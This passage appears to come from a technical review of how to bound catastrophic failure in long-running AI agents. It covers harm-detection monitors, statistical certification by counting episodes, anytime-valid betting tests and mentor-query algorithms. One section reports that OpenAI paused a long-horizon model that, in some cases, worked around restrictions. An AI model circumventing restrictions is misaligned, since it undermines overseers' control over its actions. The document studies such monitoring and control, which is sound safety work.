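| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

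The SafetyDrift result probably comes from few test runs. For every detector, the detection and false-alarm rates that Lin and colleagues report on this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. One false alarm in 27 safe runs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 19%. The other three benchmarks mostly contain immediate dangers, so they add little evidence about harm that accumulates.

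DreamGuard uses conformal calibration only to limit false alarms. Lin and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal calibration to the highest danger score in each safe calibration run, which limits how often the system stops a new safe run. The calibration gives no limit on the share of unsafe runs that get through, because it uses no unsafe runs.

Suppose the 1,000-step agent would cause harm in 4% of its episodes without a detector, and that DreamGuard performed as it did on ASSE-Security. If every intervention came in time, 0.9% of episodes would still end in harm, just within the target, and false alarms would interrupt another 9.4%. But the table also includes interventions that came after the harmful action. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. The others include runs stopped at that step, which is still in time,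 and runs stopped too late.

A developer could combine the approaches by using DreamGuard's score in CARB's gate. CARB's proof holds for any scoring rule fixed before calibration, and DreamGuard calculates its score before the action runs. Calibrating on recorded episodes, both harmful and harmless, would limit the probability that harm occurs before the agent stops. The developer would still need a ledger that detects the harm in the recorded episodes, or people to label where it occurred.

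### OpenAI's pause in internal use

Developers have also met this problem in practice, not only on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave some staff monitored access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model kept trying when earlier models would have stopped, and in some cases it worked around restrictions. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

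OpenAI says its usual controls block or ask about individual actions, but a series of acceptable-looking actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The same problem applies to the union bound. OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better in long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

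OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low-severity. The company then restored limited access, and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so an operator couldn't calculate an episode failure rate from it. The reruns also came from known incidents, and new ones may look different. After an alert, the user decides whether the model may continue, so the safeguard also depends on how well people judge a long sequence of actions.

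## Guarantees that hold while evidence accumulates

A monitor can stop some harmful episodes, but the operator still has to show that the remaining failures are rare enough. The most direct evidence is a count of failed episodes. Counting requires no theory of how errors at individual steps combine, only a way to tell afterwards whether each episode failed. It covers both a single disastrous command and harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

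### Certification by counting episodes

If an agent fails in at least 1% of its episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all succeed is at most $0.99^n$. This chance drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A developer who expects an occasional failure can plan a longer test, because one failure in 473 episodes or two in 628 support the same conclusion.

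The number of clean episodes required is roughly inversely proportional to the risk limit. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean episodes, or about three million steps for the 1,000-step agent. A limit of 0.01%, which keeps the risk of a 100-episode deployment at about 1%, requires 29,956.

Systems made of several agents can use the same test if the developer runs the whole system on every test task. Multiplying the agents' separate failure rates instead can greatly underestimate how often they fail together, for example when one copy of a model checks another. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran two copies of one model in sequence on 6,000 tasks. The first copy failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

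The count is valid only for the agent version and task mix tested. The developer must also fix the numbers of episodes and permitted failures in advance, which few teams do.

### How repeated checking spoils the test

Suppose the agent fails in exactly 1% of its episodes, so it should not pass. It has a 5.0% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure, as intended. Stopping at the first failure doesn't change this chance, because the agent has already failed the test. But if the developer keeps testing after a failure and gives the agent another chance to pass, its overall chance of passing can exceed 5%.

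A developer who sees one failure in the first 299 episodes might extend the test to 473 and accept one failure, then to 628 and accept two. Each of these tests is valid alone, but the chance that the agent passes at least one of them is 7.6% after the second and 9.3% after the third. If the developer keeps testing and checks after every episode, the agent is certain to pass eventually. If the developer instead discards each failed batch and starts again, the agent has a 40% chance of passing within ten batches of 299.

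Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships the product when the number looks good. A fixed-size test doesn't apply because the team hasn't set a sample size in advance, so it needs an anytime-valid test, which stays correct however often the team looks at the data and whenever it stops.

### A bet against the failure rate

One such test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the episode failure rate is at least 1%. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets the whole stake on each episode as follows.

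- After a clean episode, the stake is multiplied by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.0081.
- After a failed episode, the stake is multiplied by 0.2.

If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. The stake can therefore grow large only by luck or because the hypothesis is false.

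Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the luck. Suppose the gambler plans to quit as soon as the stake reaches 20. In a fair or losing game, no rule for quitting can raise the expected final stake above the initial 1. If the stake reached 20 with probability P, the expected final stake would be at least 20 × P, so P is at most 1/20. The general rule is

$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } 1/\delta) \le \delta .$$

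Ville's inequality covers every moment at once, so the developer may check the data after each episode. Markov's inequality, the standard tool for a single look at the data, gives the same limit only for one moment chosen in advance. Statisticians call a stake of this kind an e-process. It is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true.

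The stake reaches 20 after 373 episodes without a failure, and each failure adds about 200 to the number needed. The test needs more episodes than one with a fixed sample size because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

| Failures | Episodes, size fixed in advance | Episodes, bet checked at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

### Choosing the size of the bet

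The multipliers 0.998/0.99 and 0.2 suit an agent that fails in 0.2% of its episodes. The first is the probability of a clean episode at a 0.2% failure rate divided by its probability at a 1% failure rate, and the second is the same ratio for a failed episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a bet chosen this way is the same as the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

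Other bets are also valid but may be much slower. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% needs about 620 episodes on average to bring the stake to 20. If its true rate is 0.5%, gains and losses from the same bet almost cancel out, so the stake has no clear upward trend even though the agent meets the target. A bet designed for 0.5% multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99 after a success and by 0.5 after a failure, and would take this agent about 1,900 episodes on average.

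At the other extreme, a gambler can bet so much that one failure loses the whole stake. Each episode without a failure then multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 after 299 such episodes. This is the same as the fixed test that allows no failures, and it is the fastest option for an agent that never fails.

A developer who doesn't know the agent's failure rate can split the initial stake among several bets and add up the results, and the sum is still an e-process. With half the stake on the 0.2% bet and half on the 0.5% bet, an agent with no failures needs 429 episodes instead of 373, but the test now includes a bet suited to an agent that fails in 0.5% of episodes.

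Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the error rate of their certificate on simulated systems that succeeded in exactly 80% of tasks, the highest rate that should not earn a certificate. With each of six bet sizes, at most 4.7% of 8,000 runs of 500 tasks received a false certificate, within the 5% limit. The researchers report that certification took 14.6 tasks on average with the largest bet and 403.9 with the smallest, and conclude that a badly chosen bet makes certification 28 times slower.

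These figures show only how early false certificates appeared, not how quickly the test certifies a system that deserves it, because none of the simulated systems did. The largest bet loses 99% of the stake at each failure, so a system that succeeds 90% of the time would earn a certificate in fewer than a third of attempts. With the bet designed for a 90% success rate, the same system would always earn one eventually, after a little over 80 tasks on average.

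### What the certificate means after the agent gets worse

The betting argument allows episodes to depend on each other, as long as, under the hypothesis, the next episode fails with probability at least 1% whatever happened in the earlier ones. This condition is stronger than an average failure rate of 1%, as Bhardwaj and colleagues show with an extreme case. One coin flip decides whether a system succeeds at all its tasks or at none, and the developer tests the hypothesis that it succeeds at most half the time. The average success rate across such systems is exactly 50%, but with their bet the stake passes 20 after eight successes, so half of the systems receive a certificate. The certificate is accurate for the system that received it, which succeeds every time, but it would be wrong for a second system that the operator installs because of the first one's certificate.

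The certificate is also permanent. In one check of their software, Bhardwaj and colleagues let a system earn a certificate after 14 tasks and then fed in 340 failures in a row. The stake fell to nearly zero, but the certificate stayed in place. This is correct because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20, and it had already done so before the failures began.

However, a certificate that remains in force after 340 failures is evidence only that the failure rate was below 1% at some time before the certificate was issued. The rate is still below 1% if neither the agent nor its tasks have changed, but the certificate no longer applies if the developer updates the model at episode 400 or users start to request harder tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise limit the certificate's scope to particular model versions, task mixes and arrangements of agents.

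To detect a decline, the operator needs the opposite bet, against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1%. For example, each failure could multiply the stake by 5 and each clean episode by 0.95/0.99. If the agent starts to fail in 10% of episodes when the bet begins, the stake reaches 20 and raises the alarm after roughly 30 episodes, about three of which fail. If the bet began 100 clean episodes earlier, the stake has shrunk to 0.016 by the time the failures start, and the alarm takes about twice as long. The operator should therefore restart the bet regularly and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

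### Recalibrating as cases arrive

A similar problem arises with agents that can defer, because an operator who collects more calibration cases every month will want to recompute the deferral threshold each time. Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee for a calibration set of one fixed size. A stricter threshold can keep the risk within the limit with high probability at one size, but that guarantee doesn't cover all the sizes the set passes through at once as it grows.

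Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below α for every threshold in the whole sequence. The operator picks the smallest λ (the most permissive threshold) whose average loss on the n cases collected so far is at most α minus a safety margin. For losses between 0 and 1 and α up to 50%, the margin is

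$$\gamma_n = 1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\left(2\ln\left(1+\log_2\frac{n}{m}\right)+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}\right)} ,$$

where m is the number of cases at which the margin first fits within α. Before that, the agent has to defer everything.

With a 1% limit and δ at 5%, m is 718, whereas ordinary conformal risk control can set a threshold after 99 cases. With 10,000 cases, the anytime-valid rule allows 63 failures in the calibration set and the ordinary rule allows 99. The margin shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no fixed formula can do essentially better, because if the margin shrinks any faster, the true risk exceeds the limit at infinitely many sizes of the calibration set. Both the ordinary margin and the one designed for a single fixed size shrink too fast.

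In simulations, the risk often exceeded the limit at some point when thresholds used either of the older margins, but it never did in most sequences with the new margin. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the new margin needed only a slightly larger calibration set to produce prediction sets as small as those of the fixed-size method.

The calibration cases must be independent draws from the distribution that the agent will face. Hultberg and colleagues extend the method to a changed distribution, but only if the operator knows the exact importance weights, a requirement that is unrealistic for long episodes. They leave the case where the model itself is updated for future work.

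The 1,000-step agent could use the method by treating each complete episode as one case. As before, these episodes have to run without handovers on a copy of the server, so "anytime" means after any number of such test episodes. The guarantee covers every recalculation of the threshold but doesn't apply to the steps inside an episode.

### Limiting failures among released outputs

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the share of failures among the outputs the system releases. Its example is a hospital that runs its own language model to answer clinical questions. Under the hospital's contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. The limit applies to this one hospital's answers, and the hospital can't wait for a quarterly average. In each round, the model writes an answer, the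 software releases or withholds it based on a confidence score, and the automatic check then passes or fails the answer.

The method places a separate bet on each of 15 candidate thresholds.

1. Each bet is against the hypothesis that answers released at its threshold fail more often than α.
2. An answer that the threshold would have released raises the stake if it passes the check and lowers it if it fails. An answer that the threshold would have withheld leaves the stake unchanged.
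3. A threshold counts as safe once its stake reaches 30/δ. This level is so high because the 15 bets share the error budget.
4. The software uses the most permissive safe threshold, and releases nothing until there is one.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers then stays at or below α plus a slack term in every round. The slack term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers.

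The theorem requires a deterministic check that also runs on withheld answers. The model may change between rounds but not within one. The failure rate must not fall as the threshold becomes more permissive, and a safe threshold must remain safe. If a safe threshold might become unsafe, the software can restart all bets at fixed intervals, but after each restart it needs about 100 to 400 rounds before it can release answers again.

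On eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, the unfiltered models failed the check on 5% to 34% of answers. With limits between 5% and 25%, the method released 29% to 72% of the answers. The share of failures never exceeded the limit in 480 test runs, some with other limits. Khosravi and Huo also found no violations in five tests using four base models that continued to train between rounds. But the repeated runs in those tests replayed the recorded rounds in shuffled order, which removes much of the drift that the training may have caused.

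The method became much less useful when they arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders. Each of the 16 arrangements had ten runs.

| Method | Runs that exceeded the limit | Arrangements where it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 |
| Release everything | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

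The method released nothing in more than half of these arrangements, although according to the abstract it respected the limit and released answers in every test.

At a 1% limit, the method would also start very slowly. It bases the size of each bet on the average margin by which past answers stayed within the limit. That margin can't exceed one percentage point here, so the bets remain tiny. If every answer passes and δ is 5%, the stake takes about 63,000 rounds to reach the required 600, compared with 637 rounds with the largest valid bets. The slack is also large for a 1% limit. The theorem doesn't give its constants, but if the main one is 1, the slack after 10,000 released answers is 2.3 percentage points.

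When the check is fast, an operator could take the simpler option of checking every answer before release and withholding those that fail. In one of Khosravi and Huo's timing tests, the check took 59 microseconds, while generating an answer took about 17 seconds. The statistical guarantee is valuable when the verdict arrives too late to withhold an answer, for example if a person audits the answers the next day. Khosravi and Huo allow delayed verdicts. They also allow checking only a random fraction of the answers, which takes proportionally longer to certify a threshold.

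For the 1,000-step agent, each round would have to be a complete episode, and the agent would have to work on a copy of the server until the software released its changes. If each step were a round, the guarantee would limit only the share of failed steps.

### Long-run averages

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about where the cases come from. It makes the agent much more cautious after every error and slightly less cautious after every correct decision. With a 1% target, the adjustment after an error is 99 times as large as the one after a correct decision. These adjustments balance only if about one decision in 100 is an error, so the long-run error rate settles at 1% even if the agent's own actions change the cases it meets.

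An average error rate of 1% permits ten errors in every 1,000-step episode, so every episode could fail. The method also doesn't aim for fewer errors than the target, so if the agent makes none, the setting becomes less cautious until errors occur.

The developer could set the target at 0.001% of steps instead. In the long run, at most 1% of episodes would fail, because every failed episode contains at least one failed step. But the method learns mainly from errors, and at this rate there would be only one error per 100,000 steps.

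Applied to whole episodes, the method limits failures to 1% of episodes in the long run, but this is only a weak guarantee about the next episode the agent handles alone. An operator could meet the same limit without any statistics by letting the agent work until an episode fails and then giving the next 99 episodes to the mentor. If the mentor makes no errors, at most about one episode in 100 fails, even if the agent fails in every episode it runs.

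Khosravi and Huo object that an average can't undo an incident that has already happened. Their comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to adaptive conformal inference, which targets an average over all rounds, not the failure rate among released answers. Still, its 135 violations show how much the two quantities can differ.

### Alarms during an episode

All the tests so far collect evidence over many episodes. The same mathematics can combine evidence from the steps of a single episode, so that an alarm can stop the agent before it finishes. ToolChain-CRC (Opoku and Banahene) adds such an alarm to the threshold that accepts or rejects a finished run. The alarm has a stake that grows when a step's loss is above the permitted level and shrinks when it is below. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most δ in a run whose risk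 is acceptable throughout.

The theorem therefore limits false alarms, but not how many dangerous runs continue without an alarm. The alarm also depends on the audited loss of each step, which is normally known only after the run. An automatic check could supply the loss immediately, but an alarm triggered by a deleted backup would still come after the damage.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to score how well a run is going after every step. It learns from past runs how these scores develop in successful runs, which end with a correct answer, and in failing runs, which don't. At each step of a new run, it calculates how much more probable the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one.

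This ratio can be computed from the estimated chance of success. Suppose 80% of past runs succeeded, and runs with scores like the current ones succeed 40% of the time. The odds of failure have risen from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6. If the ratios were exact, they would form an e-process against the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and an alarm raised when the ratio reaches 20 would interrupt at most 5% of successful runs. No other e-process would grow faster on failing runs, measured by its average logarithm.

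In practice the ratios are estimates, and an alarm based directly on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on two of three datasets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and set the alarm at a level that few of these runs exceed. With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. The calibration runs must be independent, and new runs must resemble them.

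In tests on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, using two agents that call tools and one reasoning model, the method kept false alarms within the limit on every dataset. On a dataset of questions that require several facts, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, it stopped 78% of the runs that would have failed and 31% of those that would have succeeded. Applying the same calibration directly to the scoring model's output stopped only 36% and 12% of these runs, respectively. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early reduced the amount of generated text by 16% but lowered the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

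A limit on false alarms protects the agent's productivity, but it doesn't limit missed failures, because an alarm that never goes off also meets it. DreamGuard's calibration has the same weakness. To limit missed failures, the developer has to test the opposite hypothesis, that the run will fail, and let the agent proceed only when there is enough evidence against that hypothesis. Sadhuka and colleagues mention this in a footnote and leave the choice to the user. When the evidence is weak, the run continues under the original test but goes to a person under the reversed one.

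Suppose the 1,000-step agent would fail in 4% of its episodes without supervision. To meet the 1% target, the reversed test may clear at most a quarter of the episodes that would fail. If the developer calibrates the test with the same split of the error budget, the developer needs at least 15 failed episodes, or about 375 recorded episodes in total. The agent would have to stay read-only or work on a copy until the test clears the episode, because evidence that arrives after an irreversible action is too late to prevent it.

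The number of interruptions then depends on the scoring model. If the model separated good and bad episodes about as well as in the 78% result, the mentor would take over roughly three in ten of the episodes that would have gone well. The limit on missed failures would still hold with a weaker model, but more of the agent's work would go to the mentor.

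## Limiting the total chance of catastrophe by asking a mentor

The methods so far need recorded episodes, or test episodes in which the operator can tolerate failure. Some theorists consider a harder case, where the agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, gets one run without a reset, and can ruin that run with a single action. It learns about danger only by asking a mentor. These theorists try to limit the total chance of catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can undo, while the agent asks less and less often.

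### The chance of getting through every round

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) divide the agent's run into T rounds. In round t, the agent receives an input $x_t$, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor shows it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, a)$ of an action a is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe in this round, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule, the product of the payoffs over all T rounds is the probability that the run contains no catastrophe.

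The standard of comparison is the mentor. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and $a_t$ is the agent's action, the agent's regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99.5% and the agent avoids it with probability 99%, the regret is 0.5 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

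The run can span many episodes. A thousand episodes of the 1,000-step agent make a million rounds, and the product over those rounds is the chance that the whole deployment avoids catastrophe.

The agent never observes the payoffs. An operator can see that a backup is gone, but not that the command had a 0.3% chance of deleting it. Since the payoffs can't influence what the agent does, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that meets the theory's assumptions.

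### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Online learning theory, which studies programs that learn while they act, usually adds up losses instead of multiplying payoffs. A learner succeeds if its average regret per round goes to zero. Typical bounds allow about √T mistakes in T rounds, so the mistake rate falls from 3.2% over 1,000 rounds (32 mistakes) to 0.1% over a million (1,000 mistakes). But if every mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 73% to 0.004%.

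Keeping the total risk constant isn't enough either. An agent with a 1/T risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a long run, however large T is. The total risk has to shrink as the run gets longer, even though risk accumulates with each round. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance, so it can take smaller risks from the first round of a million-round run than it would in a thousand-round run.

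### Similar situations have similar risks

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if they carry over to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

$$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert .$$

Copying the mentor's answer from a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If the mentor deletes a log file that is 400 days old, deleting an otherwise identical one that is 401 days old is probably safe too.

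Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any action that differed from the mentor's were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't do this even when the mentor follows a simple rule.

### What happens to an agent that asks too rarely

Local generalization still isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which an agent asks the mentor shrinks to zero, there are environments where the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor's chance is zero. They construct one as follows.

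1. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. Divide the interval into f equal sections and toss a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there.
2. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section and 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. This slope is gentle enough for local generalization. Both actions are equally good at the edges, so an answer in one section gives no information about its neighbours.
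3. Suppose the agent asks at most g questions. If f is much larger than g, most sections never contain a question. In those sections the agent's choice has no connection with the coin toss, so it is wrong about half the time.
4. A wrong action costs L/(4f) on average. With about T/2 wrong actions, the agent avoids catastrophe with a probability of roughly $e^{-LT/(8f)}$, which is close to zero if f is much smaller than T.

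Choosing f = √(gT) puts f between g and T, and the ratios f/g and T/f both grow without bound if g/T goes to zero. Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million rounds. The run then has 10,000 sections, and at least 9,900 of them contain no question. The agent is wrong in about 495,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, so it has a 0.0004% chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe. Its average risk per round is only about one in 80,000, which would pass most tests of single decisions.

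The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance. But the construction depends on a mentor whose rule consists of thousands of unrelated facts, and their number grows with the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the mentor's rule can be.

### The algorithm

The guarantee requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of policies that delete log files older than some age, with one policy for each age, has VC dimension 1. Some of these policies delete a given file and others keep it, but none deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. The inputs must also be spread out, so that no region receives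 more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. If the class meets the stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension, the inputs can come in any order, even one chosen to mislead the agent.

The algorithm combines a standard learner with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

1. Before the run, replace the class with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates it, and give them equal weights.
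2. In each round, ask the mentor with a fixed probability p, whatever the input. Lower the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, draw a candidate at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it lies within a set distance, take the action. If not, ask the mentor, follow the answer and record it.

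The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the extra risk from each one. If the mentor chose the same action for an input at distance r from the current one, then under local generalization the action's extra risk is at most L × r. The regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times the largest extra risk from a single mistake.

In the earlier server example, this check would make the agent ask the mentor when it reached the unusual arrangement of files, provided that the numbers describing its situation there were far from the recorded ones.

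### A million rounds

Plaut and colleagues choose p and the distance so that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} .$$

The table works these out for a million rounds.

| Input dimensions n | Mistakes | Cost of one mistake | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 373,000 |
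| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

With one dimension, the agent asks the mentor in 10% of the rounds, and its chance of catastrophe is about one percentage point above the mentor's. With ten dimensions, it asks in 72% of the rounds, and the bound still allows a chance of catastrophe 52 points above the mentor's. Lowering that regret term to 1% would take $10^{42}$ rounds.

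The omitted factors make the figures worse. The regret bound includes the logarithm of T, which is about 14 here, so even the one-dimensional bound is closer to 14% than 1% before including L, σ and the VC dimension. These are upper limits, so the agent may do better in practice, but a developer can't rely on that when claiming a guarantee.

The cause is that covering a space with many dimensions takes a very large number of answers. Spacing the mentor's answers about 0.1 apart along each axis takes around ten answers in one dimension and around ten billion in ten dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the algorithm therefore has to use a distance of 0.27, which means it treats two situations as similar even when they differ by a quarter of the whole range.

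Describing the situation of an agent on a server takes far more than ten numbers, because it includes the task, the files, the users' permissions and everything the agent has done so far. With that many numbers, the agent keeps its guarantee only by asking the mentor at nearly every step.

A better description of the situation could reduce the number of dimensions. The theorem requires only that some description satisfying local generalization exists, and the agent only has to measure the distance from the present situation to the nearest recorded one. If the risk of a deletion depends mainly on the file's age and the number of remaining copies, n could be two. But this requires a distance measure under which no dangerous new situation counts as familiar. In a later paper, Plaut and his co-authors compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and call such detection a major open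 problem.

### When the agent's mistakes change the situation

The regret above compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs the agent reaches. So an agent has little regret if it gets itself into a position where even the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. The paper illustrates the difference with a choice between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If the agent picks the bad action, its later actions make no difference, so comparing it with the mentor only on the inputs the agent encounters gives almost no regret. In a separate run, the mentor picks the good action and collects the high reward in every later round, so the agent's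 regret over T rounds is nearly T.

The agent must now earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The algorithm is almost unchanged, and most of the new work is a proof that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe also does well in this setting.

The argument resembles the analysis of DAgger, in which the expert finishes an episode that the imitator began. Suppose the agent acts for some number of rounds and the mentor completes the run. Letting the agent act for one more round changes the probability that the run ends in a given set of states, such as those where the backup still exists. The guarantee holds for all admissible payoff functions, so it covers the case where this change is the payoff difference for the round. Adding up the changes over all rounds shows that the agent's probability of being in such a set differs from the mentor's by at most the total regret. If a catastrophe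 is permanent, this also limits the agent's extra chance of having caused one by the end. Since the reward in each round is between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward is lower than the mentor's by at most about T times the total regret.

The argument needs a version of the regret that adds up payoff differences, and the 2025 algorithm limits it to about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ with $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions. For a million rounds and $n = 1$ dimension, that gives about 31,600 questions and an extra risk of 0.03. With ten dimensions, it gives 534,000 questions and an extra risk of 0.53, and the agent might also lose more than half of the possible reward. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions grows almost as fast as $T$ when $n$ is large. They suggest starting the agent with recorded data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space of situations by answering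 questions.

### Avoiding anything without a precedent

An older line of work uses Bayesian inference instead of distances. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis in a set a weight, and raises the weights of hypotheses that predict its observations well. The true hypothesis's initial weight then matters more than the number of input dimensions.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this to an agent that maximises reward. The agent's hypotheses are models of the world. In each round, it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β, such as 95%, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case outcome among them. It asks the mentor for help when every plan is worthless in the worst case, or when, under a randomly drawn guess about the mentor and the world, the mentor would do clearly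 better.

Let E be any event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise, such as the deletion of the last backup. If w is the prior weight of the true model, then

$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w} ,$$

where $c_E$ depends on E. The bound covers the agent's entire lifetime, with no horizon T.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. If β is close enough to 1, the agent takes the imaginary world into account. Causing E is then worthless in the worst case, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. This can fail if the true model's weight falls too far, but that is unlikely for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game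 is unlikely to multiply the stake many times over.

Nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million and $c_E$ is 0.01, a 1% limit on the total chance of catastrophe requires β to leave out at most one part in ten billion. The theorem also applies to harmless events that have never happened before, so the agent tends to avoid novelty in general. The theorem gives no protection against an event once the mentor has caused it.

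Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They don't say how fast either happens, so an operator can't tell whether the agent will ask a thousand questions or a billion.

### Imitating only what every plausible model agrees on

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that only tries to copy the mentor. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the mentor's behaviour gives to that action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if one of its two leading models gives a 70% probability to the mentor archiving a file and 30% to deleting it, and the other gives 60% and 40%, the agent archives the file with probability 60%, deletes it with probability 30% and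 asks with probability 10%.

The true model stays among the leading ones for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight and α is the cut-off for counting as a leading model. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round t and A is the number of actions, then

$$E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le s, \quad\text{where}\quad s = \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

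Because the sum is finite, the agent must ask less and less often. The expected number of questions in T rounds is at most $s^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which grows more slowly than any rate in Plaut's papers. But with two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, s is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so this bound is below T only after about that many rounds.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any bad event within a fixed number of steps, provided that the event would have been very unlikely if the mentor had acted throughout. The bound weakens as the number of steps grows. With the same figures and 1,000 steps, a bound of 1% requires the event's probability under the mentor to be below one in $10^{34{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, the bound covers only events that the mentor would never cause.

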